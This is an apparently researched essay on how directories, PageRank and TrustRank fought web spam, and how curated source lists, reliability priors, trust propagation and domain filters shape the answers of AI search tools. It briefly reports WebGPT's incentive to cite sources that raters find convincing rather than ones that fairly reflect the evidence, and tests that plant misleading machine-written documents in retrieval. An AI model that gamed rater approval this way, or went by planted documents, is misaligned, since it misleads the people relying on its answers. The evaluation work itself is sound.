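Spammers who built link farms also had a reason to target directories. Directory pages tended to have high PageRank, so a listing was valuable even if nobody clicked on it. Suppose a directory page has 1,000 times the minimum score m and lists 50 sites. Each site receives α · 1,000m/50 = 20αm, as much as it would get from 20 boosting pages. A spammer who got a site past one careless editor could avoid building those pages.

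Some spammers avoided editors' review by buying the domain names of listed sites after the owners let them expire. The buyer could fill the site with spam and keep the listing, which an editor had approved for the old content, along with any other links to the old site. DMOZ regularly removed expired domains for this reason, but its link checker, Robozilla, might not flag a site that a new owner had quickly filled with pages.

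Spammers also copied whole sections of DMOZ or Yahoo. People may link to a copied directory because it is useful, and a hidden link on the copy can then pass some of the ranking score from those links to a spam page. DMOZ had invited others to republish its listings, which made a spammer's copy harder to tell from a legitimate one.

### Biases in a directory

English-language sites fell from almost 75% of DMOZ's listings in 2003 to about two thirds in May 2005, as listings in other languages grew faster. By then the directory covered 75 languages. It is uncertain how much of the skew towards English came from the editors, because the web itself was also skewed towards English at the time. Only a comparison with the web's mix of languages could separate the two.

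DMOZ's layout is better evidence of its founders' point of view. Almost all of its sixteen top-level categories were for sites in English, and sites in every other language went under a single category called "World".

Skrenta had built the first version of the tree by hand from a list of groups on Usenet, a network of discussion forums that predates the web. The forum comp.ai.alife, for example, became Computers/AI/Artificial_Life. Computers, Games and Shopping were top-level categories, while religion, politics and law were not. Editors often changed the lower levels after discussion, but the sixteen main categories stayed the same. The directory's front page left out one of them, Adult, although the downloadable data included it.

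This affected how many clicks it took to reach a subject and which subjects visitors came across without looking for them, but it didn't keep any site out of the directory.

### Advertising and hidden favours

In an appendix to their 1998 paper, Brin and Page warned that search engines funded by advertising would be "inherently biased towards the advertisers". Their prototype's top results for "cellular phone" included a study of how phone use distracts drivers. They doubted that a search engine paid to show phone advertisements could justify that result to its advertisers.

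"The Anatomy of a Large-Scale Hypertextual Web Search Engine" describes two early signs that money could bias search results. OpenText reportedly sold companies the top position for particular queries, which caused an uproar, and it ceased to be a viable search engine. Another major search engine did not return a large airline's home page when people searched for the airline's name, a query on which the airline had bought an expensive advertisement. This might have been a coincidence, given how poor search results were in those years. But the search company had little reason to fix the problem, because a better result would have made the advertisement unnecessary.

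Brin and Page worried most about a bias that users wouldn't see. A search company could slightly raise its friends' scores and lower its competitors'. They thought this would be very hard to detect and that the market would probably tolerate it. They proposed a competitive, transparent search engine run by academics. Google instead became a company that sold advertising, and by 2004, according to the National Research Council, advertisements were the main source of income for commercial search and directory services. Google therefore had the incentive its founders had described, though this isn't evidence that it acted on that incentive.

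In *Shaping the Web* (2000), Introna and Nissenbaum argued more broadly that search engines systematically exclude some kinds of sites and give prominence to others, partly by design and partly by accident, and that this is a political matter as well as a technical one. They doubted that market competition would correct it. Brin and Page's examples suggest that they were right to separate open bias from hidden bias on this point. Customers could punish OpenText because they knew what it was selling, but they can't leave a search engine over a ranking bonus they don't know about.

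In a sample of 7 million AltaVista queries from 2001, the tenth result was about a fortieth as likely to attract a click as the first (Fortunato, Flammini and colleagues, 2006, *Topical interests and the mitigation of search engine bias*). One reply, in *Does Google shape what we know?*, is that search engines only channel attention towards content that other people have made, but this underrates how much the channelling matters.

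### Did ranking make popular sites more popular?

If an engine puts popular pages first, more people see them and link to them, which raises their rank further. A good new page may never attract enough links to rank well. Some writers called the expected outcome "googlearchy".

In *Impact Of Search Engines On Page Popularity*, Cho and Roy (2004) looked for this effect in 154 sites picked from DMOZ, which they downloaded twice over seven months. The 20% of pages that began with the most incoming links gained more than 70% of the new ones, while the bottom 60% gained almost none.

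The pattern is clear, but search engines may not have caused it. People link to pages they have come across, and they would come across well-linked pages more often even without a search engine. Relative to the links they already had, pages between the 60th and 80th percentiles also gained links faster than the top 20%.

Cho and Roy couldn't observe a web without search engines, so they compared two mathematical models. In one, people discover pages only by following links at random. In the other, they discover pages only through an engine that lists popular pages first. A new page took 60 times longer to become popular in the second model. Others have often repeated this figure, but it is a model's prediction, not a measurement.

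Fortunato and colleagues tested that kind of prediction against traffic data for 28,164 sites. They measured how steeply a site's share of traffic, t, rises with its number of incoming links, L. If t is proportional to L^γ, then γ = 1 means ten times the links bring ten times the traffic, as random surfing would produce. A γ above 1 means popular sites get a further advantage.

The traffic predicted by the googlearchy argument can be calculated from three relationships. PageRank is roughly proportional to the number of links to a page. A page's position in the ranking, counted from the top, varies as PageRank to the power −1.1, and the chance of a click varies as position to the power −1.6. Multiplying the exponents predicts that traffic grows as the number of links to the power γ, with γ about 1.8. Cho and Roy's figures for the same relationships give 2.25. Actual traffic grew more slowly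 than either prediction, with γ about 0.8 over the range where a single power fits.

| | γ | Traffic for a site with ten times the links |
|---|---|---|
| Random surfing | 1 | 10 times |
| Search, with exponents from Fortunato and colleagues | 1.8 | 63 times |
| Search, with exponents from Cho and Roy | 2.25 | 178 times |
| Actual traffic | 0.8 | 6 times |

Fortunato and colleagues attribute the mismatch between the simple search model and real traffic to people asking specific questions. The model ranks every page on the web in one list, but a query about the bridge at Marrow Ferry brings up only the few pages that mention it, so a page that ranks millionth on the web can come first. When they simulated 4.5 million queries with realistic numbers of results, the simulated traffic closely matched the real traffic curve.

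The traffic data have weaknesses. They came from people who had installed a toolbar made by the company Alexa, and these people may not be typical. The data include visits from bookmarks and emails as well as searches, and a snapshot of traffic can't show whether the gap between sites is growing. The simulation assumes that a popular page is no more likely than an obscure one to match a query.

The two sets of measurements are compatible, because popular pages can collect most of the new links while receiving less traffic per link. The traffic data are strong evidence against a 60-fold delay, but popular pages still have a large head start. However, a later paper, *Quantifying Biases in Online Information Exposure* (2018), compared traffic with PageRank and found that high-ranking targets received more than a proportional share. Those results cover several categories of traffic, so they can't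 be attributed to search alone. Some of the imbalance may also not be bias, since some sites are popular because they are good.

### Who could corrupt each, and at what price

| Abuse | Who could do it | Price | Who could notice | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Editor favours own site or deletes a rival's | A volunteer whom DMOZ had accepted | Unpaid work | The rival; other editors of the category | Restore the listing; remove the editor |
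| Business pays to stay listed | Any business that Yahoo's editors approved | $299 a year | Everyone | None, since Yahoo's rules required it |
| Spammer takes over a listed domain | Whoever bought the expired name | The price of the name | Anyone who opened the link | Delete the listing |
| Keyword stuffing | Any site owner | Almost nothing | Anyone who read the page's code | Give the abused text less weight |
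| Link farm | Anyone with enough pages | Domain names and hosting | Mainly the search company | Find the farm and discount its links |
| Search company favours its friends | The company's own staff | Nothing | Almost nobody outside | Public exposure, if it ever came |

Researchers have measured how common web spam is, but the evidence on corrupt directory editors is mostly anecdotal, so the two kinds of abuse can be compared by reach but not by frequency. A new DMOZ editor controlled a small part of the directory and had to earn other editors' trust to get more, while a spammer could aim a link farm at any query without needing anyone's trust.

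Errors in a directory were also easier to correct, because an editor could change one listing without affecting the rest. But the correction then had to reach other sites that used the directory's data. In September 2006, DMOZ knew of 551 such sites, and its licence required them to keep checking for updates and to stop using old versions. A search company could act against thousands of spam pages at once by changing its formula, but the change might also demote honest sites that resembled them, and spammers could study the new results and adapt. In 2004 search engines still relied on methods that Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina describe as "often manual", which means that people were judging individual sites, as directory editors did, but after software had ranked them.

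## How can a human list steer an algorithmic ranking?

Checking sites for spam by hand was slow and expensive, so Gyöngyi and colleagues developed TrustRank, which requires people to check only a small group of sites, called the seed set. An algorithm then uses links to infer how far to trust the rest.

Developers of AI search tools also have only a few human judgements to apply to an enormous web, but they can apply them in more places. A source list can be anything from a request in the prompt to a strict limit on which sources are indexed. In the weaker uses, the model or the ranking can still override the list.

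### How TrustRank works

TrustRank assumes that good pages seldom link to bad ones. A spam page exists to fool search engines, so someone who maintains a useful page has little reason to send readers to it. A link from a good page is therefore evidence in favour of its target. Spammers often link to good pages too, so such links are no evidence about the page they come from.

Spammers can break the assumption by tricking good sites into linking to spam. They post these links on unmoderated message boards. They also build "honey pots", which, like the copied directories, attract honest links with useful material and contain hidden links to spam.

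The simplest way to use the assumption would be to call every page within a few clicks of an approved page good. Gyöngyi and colleagues show how this can fail, using an example of seven pages in which pages 1 to 4 are good, pages 5 to 7 are bad, and one careless link leads from page 4 to page 5. If people have approved pages 1 and 3, going two clicks out correctly adds pages 2 and 4, but a third click adds page 5. Trust should therefore fall with distance from the approved pages. It should also fall with the number of links on a page, since someone who links to hundreds of sites has probably checked each one less carefully than someone who links to three.

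PageRank's formula already does both. A page passes on only a fraction α of its score, and divides that among its links. TrustRank changes only the last term, which in PageRank gives every page the same small starting amount:

t = αTt + (1 − α)d.

Here t is the list of trust scores and T is the same table of links as before. The list d gives 1/k to each of the k seed pages that people have approved and zero to every other page. When the imaginary surfer gets bored, they now jump only to an approved page.

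### Seven pages, worked through

Gyöngyi and colleagues choose the pages for an expert to check by running PageRank with every link reversed. This favours pages from which a reader can reach many others. In the example, pages 2, 4 and 5 rank highest. The expert approves 2 and 4 and rejects 5, so d is 1/2 for each of pages 2 and 4. The table compares the published TrustRank scores for α = 0.85 with ordinary PageRank scores on the same links.

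| Page | Quality | Links to | PageRank | TrustRank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Good | 2 | 0.02 | 0 |
| 2 | Good (seed) | 3, 4 | 0.16 | 0.18 |
| 3 | Good | 2 | 0.14 | 0.12 |
| 4 | Good (seed) | 5 | 0.09 | 0.15 |
| 5 | Bad | 6, 7 | 0.10 | 0.13 |
| 6 | Bad | 3 | 0.06 | 0.05 |
| 7 | Bad | None | 0.06 | 0.05 |

Page 4 gets 0.85 × 0.18/2 from page 2 and 0.15 × 1/2 for being a seed, for a total of 0.15. Its only link goes to page 5, a spam page, which receives 0.85 × 0.15 = 0.13. That careless link puts page 5 above page 3, which is a good page. Page 1 is also good, but it scores zero because no page links to it and the expert didn't check it.

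Page 5 gets this score even though the expert had already examined and rejected it. The formula doesn't use rejections, since d gives a rejected page the same zero as a page that nobody has examined. A search company could delete the page, but TrustRank itself spreads only approval along links.

The example has twelve pairs of one good page and one bad page. PageRank and TrustRank each rank the bad page first in four of them. The example therefore shows how TrustRank works but gives no reason to prefer it to PageRank. The evidence for preferring it comes from its results on the real web.

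### 178 seeds for 31 million sites

Gyöngyi and colleagues tested TrustRank on AltaVista's index, treating each of its 31 million sites as a single page. They ranked the sites by reversed PageRank and took the top 25,000. Many near the top were spam, mainly because they had copied the DMOZ directory, and its huge number of outgoing links raised their rank.

The researchers removed the copies by dropping every site that no major web directory listed. That left about 7,900 sites, and a sample of the dropped ones contained very few reputable sites. Thousands of unpaid directory editors had therefore done the first round of vetting in this experiment, although TrustRank is often described as a small expert list extended by an algorithm.

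The researchers then examined the top 1,250 remaining sites and accepted 178, or one in seven. A site had to be free of spam. It also had to be controlled by a clearly identifiable organisation, such as a government body, university or company, because the researchers expected such sites to stay good for longer. The second rule resembles Steven Kassel's insistence on licensed tax advisers, and it would have excluded most sites run by private individuals, even good ones.

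For the test, they ranked all the sites by PageRank and divided them into 20 groups with equal total scores. The first group had 86 sites and the last had 5 million. They drew 50 sites from each group, and Gyöngyi, who had learned by watching professional spam hunters, spent weeks judging them. Of these 1,000 sites, 613 were good and 135 were spam. The other 252 could not be used, mostly because they were empty, no longer existed or were duplicates under another name. These included 43 sites, mainly East Asian, that Gyöngyi could not judge because they had no English translation. The results are therefore weak evidence about sites in those languages, and the same language barrier would keep a reviewer from approving such sites as seeds.

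TrustRank's top five groups contained almost no spam. In PageRank's groups, which were the same sizes, spam made up nearly 20% of the sites in the second group and reached 50% in the ninth and tenth. Under TrustRank, spam sites from PageRank's second group fell by seven groups on average, while most good sites kept about the same position. This is a strong result for so little checking, although the person who judged the sites also helped invent the method.

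TrustRank was much less effective further down the ranking. In its eleventh group, 31% of the sites were spam. Keeping only the top ten groups would have discarded 45% of the good sites in the sample, and 14% of the remaining sites would still have been spam, compared with 18% in the whole sample. More than 13 million sites had no incoming links and so scored zero unless they were seeds. Gyöngyi and colleagues didn't think this mattered much, because such sites rank low anyway. That is reasonable for popular queries, but less so for questions that only an obscure page can answer.

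TrustRank is also designed to detect spam, not mistakes. In the four-page web around Marrow Ferry, suppose people check only the county archive, which has the right date for the bridge, and make it the seed. The archive links to the town's page, which links to the hobbyist's page with the wrong date. The formula then gives the town 0.46, the hobbyist 0.39 and the archive 0.15. This is an improvement on PageRank, which gave the hobbyist eight times the archive's score, but the wrong date still ranks above the right one. The hobbyist is honest, and TrustRank's assumption doesn't rule out good pages linking to honest errors.

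### Which subjects have seeds?

A set of 178 sites can't represent every subject on the web. Wu, Goel and Davison objected in *Topical TrustRank* that good pages on a subject without seeds may get little or no trust, while subjects with many seeds get too much. If more seeds are about sport than about image processing, a spam page that gets a link from one sports page by trickery may outrank honest pages about image processing.

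The bias follows from the formula, which is linear in d. If mᵢ of the m seeds belong to topic i, and tᵢ is the list of scores that those seeds would produce alone, then

t = Σ (mᵢ/m) tᵢ.

A topic with half the seeds gets half the weight. Wu and colleagues instead calculated scores for each topic separately and added them with equal weights.

They tested this on a site map from a Swiss search engine, which covered about 350,000 Swiss sites and came with a list of 3,589 known spam sites. Their seeds were 20,005 sites from a Swiss directory with 20 topics. They again cut the ranking into 20 groups and counted the spam sites in the top ten.

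| Ranking | Spam sites in the top ten groups |
|---|---|
| PageRank | 90 |
| TrustRank | 58 |
| Topical TrustRank | 42 |
| Topical TrustRank with finer topics and better seeds | 33 |

When Wu and colleagues split the seeds at random instead of by topic, the count varied between 46 and 74, so the topics themselves made a difference. They acknowledge that equal weights move spam in small topics up the ranking.

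Directories, whose editors had already filled every topic with sites, improved coverage, but not as much as the researchers had hoped. In a second experiment, on a crawl of 65 million pages from January 2001, they used 194,000 pages from DMOZ as seeds, and about 80% of the crawl still received no trust. The Swiss directory also contained 95 of the known spam sites, which then counted as trusted seeds.

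Most of the pages that TrustRank demoted in the crawl were not spam. Wu and colleagues checked 148 pages that had dropped to a lower group under TrustRank than under PageRank, and found that only 30 were spam. The topical version did better, with 50 out of 164. A low trust score is weak evidence against a page, because it usually means only that the page is far from anything a person has approved.

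### Training a model on judgements of sources

Language models offered a way to extend human judgement without following links. In *WebGPT* (2021), Nakano, Hilton and colleagues at OpenAI trained a version of GPT-3 to use a text-only web browser. The model could search Bing, open pages, collect quotations and write an answer with references. It first learned from about 6,000 human demonstrations. Others then compared some 21,500 pairs of answers, with instructions to consider whether trustworthy sources supported each claim. A second model learned to predict which answer people would prefer, and the system used it to pick the best of many attempts.

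Raters preferred the best version's answers to those of the human demonstrators 56% of the time, and to the top-voted answers on Reddit 69% of the time. Unlike a list, this approach can handle a site that no editor has seen. But the resulting preferences are stored in the model's parameters, so nobody can read them, remove an entry or explain to a site's owner why the site ranks badly.

Nakano and colleagues warned that training on people's preferences also gave the model an incentive to gather references that raters would find convincing, even if they didn't reflect the evidence fairly. On trick questions, it sometimes quoted very unreliable sources. The researchers also used an explicit list of two sites, Reddit and Quora, which they removed from the search results so that the model couldn't copy answers from them.

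### Five ways to apply a source list

Developers can apply a readable, editable list to AI retrieval in five main ways. The table lists them from weakest to strongest.

| Method | What happens to a page from an unapproved site | What has to work |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt instruction | The model may still read it and cite it | The model follows the instruction |
| Credibility label | The model reads it with a low rating attached | The model takes account of the rating |
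| Reliability prior | It drops in the ranking, but can still win if it is relevant enough | The priors are sensible |
| Domain filter | The search tool leaves it out | The tool applies the filter correctly |
| Closed corpus | It isn't in the index | People vet the collection well |

### Prompt instructions and labels

The easiest method is to put an instruction in the prompt. OpenAI's *Web search* guide for developers includes a sample prompt about the economic impact of semaglutide, a diabetes drug, with an instruction to prioritise peer-reviewed research, health organisations such as the WHO, regulatory agencies, or drug companies' earnings reports. The phrase "peer-reviewed research" is shorter than any list of web addresses that could express it. But the model has to determine which pages qualify, and it may not follow the instruction, as was also possible with the preferred sites in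 the Icelandic experiment.

Providers acknowledge in their instructions that a prompt alone doesn't guarantee how a model will search. Anthropic tells developers that a prompt can make Claude search more or less readily, but that enforcing a maximum number of searches requires a setting. According to OpenAI's *web search* instructions for its agent tools, asking for a search in the prompt does nothing if the developer hasn't included the search tool.

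A credibility label attaches a rating to each passage, which gives the model something more specific to act on. Li and Chen (2026), in *Feedback-Assisted Trust Propagation over Document Relation Graphs for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, tested labels separately from other uses of the same ratings. They took 300 questions from each of three public question sets and, for half of the questions, added fluent, machine-written documents that supported a wrong answer. Their system gave every document a trust score between 0 and 1. The results below are for Gemini 2.5 Flash on one of the question sets.

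| How the system used trust scores | Answers containing the correct answer | True documents among the five that the model read |
|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 28% | 54% |
| As labels, before optimising the scores | 27% | 54% |
| As labels, after optimising the scores | 35% | 54% |
| To choose documents, after optimising | 41% | 87% |
| As labels and to choose documents, after optimising | 46% | 88% |

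Warning labels did not help when the scores behind them were poor. With good scores, labels raised accuracy by seven percentage points, even though the model received the same mixture of true and false documents. Using those scores to filter out false documents worked better, raising accuracy by thirteen points.

### Reliability priors

A reliability prior acts on the ranking, before the model reads anything. The simplest version multiplies a document's relevance to the question by the prior for its source:

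score = relevance × prior.

Suppose someone asks when the Marrow Ferry bridge opened. The hobbyist's page is entirely about the bridge and has a relevance of 0.80. The archive's page lists all the county's public works and has a relevance of 0.60. Suppose also that blogs have a prior of 0.50 and government sites have one of 0.90.

| Page | Date given | Relevance | Prior | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
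| Hobbyist | 1913 (wrong) | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| County archive | 1931 (right) | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.54 |

The archive moves to the top. But the hobbyist would rank first again if its page were more than 0.90/0.50 = 1.8 times as relevant as the archive's. If the archive's page had a relevance of 0.40, for example, the hobbyist would score 0.40 and the archive 0.36. Choosing the priors means deciding how much relevance to give up for a better source.

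These two priors come from *Source-Aware Reranking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon, 2026). The paper's full scale gives 0.95 to peer-reviewed work, 0.90 to government, 0.75 to established news, 0.70 to organisations' reports, 0.50 to blogs, 0.40 to users' posts, 0.35 to unknown sources and 0.30 to AI-generated text. The two researchers set these numbers by judgement and did not check them against any independent measure of credibility.

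They tested the scale on 120 health documents, ten of which they had written to mislead, using ten questions and the top five documents for each. The share of documents relevant to the question rose from 0.48 to 0.72. This is surprising because a source's reputation has nothing to do with its subject. Most likely, the relevant documents in this small collection happened to come from highly rated types of source, so the gain may not carry over to other collections.

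The priors only slightly reduced the number of misleading documents, from 16 of the 50 places to 14. The number fell for four questions, stayed the same for four and rose for two. Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon think it rose for those two because the priors lowered the ranking of harmless documents with low ratings, and misleading ones took their places.

The test was also favourable because every misleading document was correctly labelled as AI-generated or user-generated text. Misleading documents were harder to suppress when they were falsely labelled as a more trusted type of source. The system applied the priors only to the 15 documents most similar to the question, so a government page ranked sixteenth could not benefit.

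The gap between the priors matters more than their exact values. On four of the questions, the share of relevant documents was 0.50 without priors, 0.55 when the highest and lowest priors differed by 0.25, and 0.80 when they differed by 0.65. A developer who assigns similar priors to every source will barely change the ranking.

Li and Chen add trust and relevance instead of multiplying them, weighting trust at 0.6 and relevance at 0.4. The choice matters when a trusted page is off topic. If one page has a trust of 0.9 and a relevance of 0.2, and another has a trust of 0.3 and a relevance of 0.9, adding gives them 0.62 and 0.54, so the trusted page ranks first although it barely bears on the question. Multiplying gives 0.18 and 0.27, which puts the relevant page first. Li and Chen also found that accuracy slipped when they weighted trust too heavily.

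### Estimating reliability by cross-checking sources

Setting priors by hand takes work and invites argument. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Estimation of Source Reliability* (Hwang, Park and colleagues, 2024) instead calculates them in four steps from how often sources agree with one another.

1. The system puts a set of test questions to each source separately. A language model answers from that source's documents alone, or replies that it doesn't know.
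2. Every source starts with one vote, and the answer with the most votes wins each question.
3. A source's reliability, w, is the share of its answers that match the winners. Replies of "I don't know" don't count.
4. Each source's vote becomes v = Nw − 1, where N is the number of sources. The system then repeats the process from the voting stage until the numbers settle.

The formula in the last step comes from the fact that N sources can give at most N different answers. A source that matches the winner only 1/N of the time does no better than chance, so it gets no vote. If it does worse, its vote counts against the answers it gives.

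One of their questions asks when the eighth season of the TV series *Shameless* came back. Three of the six sources have no answer. Two sources with estimated reliabilities of 0.26 and 0.32 give November 2018, and one with 0.89 gives November 2017, which is correct. A simple majority vote would choose 2018, but the weighted votes are (6 × 0.26 − 1) + (6 × 0.32 − 1) = 1.48 for 2018 and 6 × 0.89 − 1 = 4.34 for 2017.

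In most of the tests, Hwang and colleagues generated true and false documents and assigned them to invented sources whose reliability they controlled. The accuracy of simple majority voting dropped sharply when more than four of nine sources were mostly false, while the weighted version held up well. With 1,000 sources, the system could cut computation by 99% by consulting only the four most reliable sources that had something relevant to the question, and accuracy fell only from 78.0% to 76.8%. When it used the four most reliable sources regardless of relevance, accuracy was 68.9%.

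They also estimated the reliability of three real sources, two politicians and an account on X, and compared the results with verdicts from fact-checking.

| Source | Claims | Estimated reliability | Share that fact-checking found true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Politician A | 388 | 0.18 | 0.17 |
| Politician B | 104 | 0.54 | 0.61 |
| Account on X | 244 | 0.66 | 0.74 |

The estimates put the three in the right order and were fairly close. But the system checked each claim against the top 20 Google News results, so it still relied on Google's choice of sources.

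Cross-checking measures agreement, which is a good guide to truth only when sources make their mistakes independently. If most local websites had copied the hobbyist's date for the bridge, the first vote would choose 1913, and the county archive's estimated reliability would fall even though its date was correct. Hwang and colleagues add that specialised subjects may have too few sources to compare, and that the estimates would lag if a reliable source suddenly began publishing falsehoods, for example after someone hacked its account.

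### Spreading human verdicts between documents

Li and Chen's method combines cross-checking with human verdicts on some of the documents. It resembles TrustRank in that it spreads a few judgements over a large collection, but it spreads them through agreement and contradiction instead of links. A small language model compares the documents in pairs. The system then looks for the trust scores, τ, that make the sum of three kinds of penalty as small as possible:

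- w(τᵢ − τⱼ)² for two documents that agree or come from the same source, which pulls their scores together
- w(τᵢ + τⱼ − 1)² for two documents that contradict each other, so that both can't score highly
- (τᵢ − y)² for a document that a person has judged, where y is close to 1 for "reliable" and close to 0 for "unreliable".

The weight w is the system's confidence that the two documents really do agree or disagree.

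The archive and the hobbyist contradict each other about the bridge. Until a person judges one of them, any two scores that add up to 1 satisfy the second penalty equally well, so the comparison can't show which date is right. If one reader marks the archive as reliable, its score moves towards 1 and the hobbyist's towards 0. The score of a blog that repeats the 1913 date also falls, though nobody has judged the blog or the hobbyist's page. This method can therefore spread disapproval from one page to another, which TrustRank could not do.

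With verdicts on 30% of the documents, the share of true documents among the top five rose from 38–57% to 77–96%, depending on the question set and search method. Strong models gained as much as weak ones. The share of GPT-5's answers that contained the correct answer rose by 23 percentage points, averaged over the three question sets. Even when 40% of the verdicts were wrong, the method did better than using no verdicts.

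These figures overstate how well the method would work in practice, because the setting was artificial. Li and Chen simulated the human verdicts from labels they already had. For two of the three question sets, they also invented the sources and gave each one only true or only false documents, which made it easy to infer the quality of one document from another in the same source. They also ran these two question sets without the invented sources.

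| Method | True documents among the top five |
|---|---|
| No trust scores | 51% |
| Verdicts applied only to the documents judged | 62% |
| Verdicts spread through agreement and contradiction | 79% |
| Verdicts spread through invented sources too | 92% |

The rise from 62% to 79% is the best evidence that spreading the verdicts helps.

It is unclear how the method would work at the scale of the web. Each collection had only about 800 to 1,000 documents, and comparing their pairs took 10 to 18 minutes. The number of pairs grows with the square of the number of documents, so a collection of a million would take about thirty years on the same hardware, unless the software skipped most of the pairs. Most of the benefit came from verdicts on the first 10% of documents, but that is still a far larger share than the 178 sites in 31 million that TrustRank needed.

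### Domain filters

A domain filter excludes sites no matter how relevant their pages are. OpenAI's search tool accepts up to 100 allowed domains or up to 100 blocked ones. OpenAI's example limits a search about semaglutide and diabetes to PubMed, ClinicalTrials.gov, the WHO, the CDC and the FDA. It also blocks Reddit, Quora and Wikipedia, which is redundant because none of them is on the allowed list.

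Other providers set different rules. Perplexity's search service allows at most 20 entries in a filter, according to *Perplexity Search*, TanStack's documentation of a programming library for the service. An entry can cover a whole top-level domain, such as all addresses that end in ".gov". Google's cloud service lets developers exclude domains from search results, with a default limit of 2,000 according to Google's Java reference. In *How to enable domain filtering in Gemini search grounding?*, a thread on Google's developer forum, Tian_Zhh asked how to restrict results to chosen sites. Someone replied that the Gemini API's standard search grounding had no domain filter and recommended Vertex AI Search, a separate product.

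| Search tool | Only these sites | Never these sites |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Up to 100 | Up to 100 |
| Anthropic | Yes | Yes, but not together with an allowed list |
| Perplexity | Up to 20 entries | Up to 20 entries, but not together with an allowed list |
| Google Cloud | Through Vertex AI Search | Up to 2,000 by default |

An allowed list of 100 entries is tiny compared with DMOZ's millions of listings, though one entry can admit a very large site. PubMed alone indexes tens of millions of papers, including weak and retracted ones. The filter doesn't separate those from sound papers, so the search tool's ranking and the model still have to.

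Small differences in how tools apply a list can also change its effect. Anthropic's *Server tools* instructions explain that an entry for a domain also covers its subdomains, and that an entry can name one section of a site, such as example.com/blog. Section entries work in searches, but Anthropic's separate tool for opening a page at a known address matches only whole domains, so a section entry never matches anything there. A developer who blocks one section of a site and gives both tools the same list would keep that section out of Claude's search results but would not stop Claude from opening its pages.

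Filters may also fail. In a thread on OpenAI's forum, *Web_search filters.blocked_domains appears to be ignored in some cases*, a developer reported that blocked domains appeared among the sources in 13 of 213 tests. The number varied from run to run and once reached 65. Another participant couldn't reproduce the problem, and the developer didn't see it again in two or three later runs. It may have been a temporary fault or a mistake in the developer's code. OpenAI's tool can return every address the model consulted, including those it didn't cite, so developers can easily check whether a filter worked.

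### Closed corpora

A closed corpus goes further than a filter, because unapproved pages never enter the index. Google's Developer Knowledge API, for example, searches only public pages from a published list of Google's own documentation sites. Google aims to index new or changed pages within 48 hours. Developers can limit a search to one or more of these sites but can't extend it to the rest of the web.

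Such a corpus is only as good as its process for admitting pages. Google's service admits whatever the company publishes on those sites. That suits questions about how to use Google's products, but not questions about whether they are better than a competitor's. The Icelandic archive was stricter because editors had approved every article.

OpenAI has a similar-looking setting that limits its search tool to stored copies of pages instead of live ones. This keeps out anything published since the copies were made, but no person has vetted the stored pages, so it is still open-web retrieval.

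Even the strictest list has no effect if the model answers without searching. OpenAI's example with the five medical sites uses the "auto" setting, which lets the model skip the search. The developer has to change the setting to "required" to prevent this.

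## Do vetted sources make AI answers more accurate and honest?

Vetted sources can make AI answers more accurate, but this depends on whether the sources cover the question. When researchers limited three AI search models to two medical sites, the share of correct answers rose by 8 to 18 percentage points, but the questions were drawn from those sites' own guidelines. At the University of Iceland's service on the European Union, the vetted archive covered only about half the questions, and answers drawn from it were about as accurate as those from the open web.

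Good sources do less for honesty than for accuracy. A model with excellent sources may still answer when it should abstain, or cite a reputable page for a claim the page doesn't contain.

### Two neurology sites against the open web

A domain filter lets researchers change only an AI system's sources. In *Evaluating Web Retrieval–Assisted Large Language Models With and Without Whitelisting*, Masanneck, Epping and colleagues (2025) used one to test three Perplexity search models on 130 neurology questions. Half asked for facts and half described a patient. Each model answered every question four times with access to the whole web, then four more times with a filter that allowed only aan.com, the American Academy of Neurology's site, and neurology.org, which hosts the academy's journals.

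Two neurologists rated each answer correct, inaccurate or wrong without knowing which setup produced it, and a third settled their disagreements. The researchers also tested OpenEvidence, a tool for health professionals that searches its own index of biomedical literature, which is close to a curated corpus.

| System | Underlying model | Correct on the open web | Correct with the two-site filter |
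|---|---|---|---|
| Sonar | Llama 3.3 70B | 60% | 78% |
| Sonar-Pro | Llama 3.3 70B, with room for more text | 80% | 88% |
| Sonar-Reasoning-Pro | DeepSeek-R1 | 81% | 89% |
| OpenEvidence | Undisclosed | 82%, from its own index | |

Weak pages seem to have caused some of the errors, at least for plain Sonar, the weakest model. Its answers had half the odds of a better rating if they cited a blog, a news site or another non-professional source, and about twice the odds if they cited the academy or its journals. For Sonar-Reasoning-Pro, neither kind of source made a significant difference, perhaps because a better model can discount a poor page.

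### What the neurology result leaves open

The questions came from the academy's guidelines, and the filter directed the models to the two sites that publish those guidelines. So the approved sites, besides being reputable, contained the answers. A hospital can choose reputable sites for its filter, but it can't know in advance that they will cover every question its doctors ask.

Masanneck and colleagues acknowledge this problem. But they had paraphrased some of the questions, and no model came close to a perfect score, so they argue that the models weren't simply matching the wording of a page. They also argue that OpenEvidence did about as well with a much broader range of literature, which suggests that the authority of the sources mattered more than the particular sites.

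The second reply is weak because OpenEvidence's 82% is about what the two stronger Perplexity models scored on the open web, so vetted literature in general gave no visible advantage over them. OpenEvidence may run on a weaker model, which would hide such an advantage, but even then its score wouldn't support the argument. The researchers suggest a better test, keeping the American questions but limiting the search to European guidelines.

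The filter removed a similar share of each model's less-than-correct answers: 45% for plain Sonar, 39% for Sonar-Pro and 42% for Sonar-Reasoning-Pro. The stronger models gained only 8 points, compared with 18 for the weakest, because they had fewer of these answers to begin with. Their smaller gains therefore don't show that filters matter less as models improve.

More disappointingly, the filter did little to reduce the most dangerous answers from the two stronger models. The neurologists rated an answer "wrong" if it didn't properly answer the question, or if it was incorrect, very incomplete or potentially harmful. Plain Sonar gave such answers 11.7% of the time on the open web, and the filter cut that rate by a third. For the two stronger models, the rate hardly changed, and their gains came from turning partly flawed answers into correct ones.

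Some of the remaining errors had little to do with the choice of sites. In an earlier test on the same questions, GPT-4o had direct access to only the relevant guidelines and still scored one or two points below the best filtered models. These models are all old now. Newer ones may interpret guidelines more accurately, in which case they would make fewer errors with the filter and probably without it too.

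### An archive that could answer half the questions

The Icelandic experiment tested a vetted collection that nobody had matched to the questions. Einarsson and colleagues had a language model write the 287 questions using material from a site that fact-checks the referendum debate. Five social science students with a background in European affairs reviewed 449 of the 574 answers the system gave in its two modes. They marked each answer on seven yes-or-no criteria, such as whether it addressed the question and whether it was factually accurate, and separately flagged any cited source they thought was unfit.

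| Criterion | Archive | Web |
|---|---|---|
| Answers the question | 48.5% | 91.5% |
| Factually accurate, among answers that address the question | 89% | 85% |
| Relevant sources, among the same answers | 78% | 65% |
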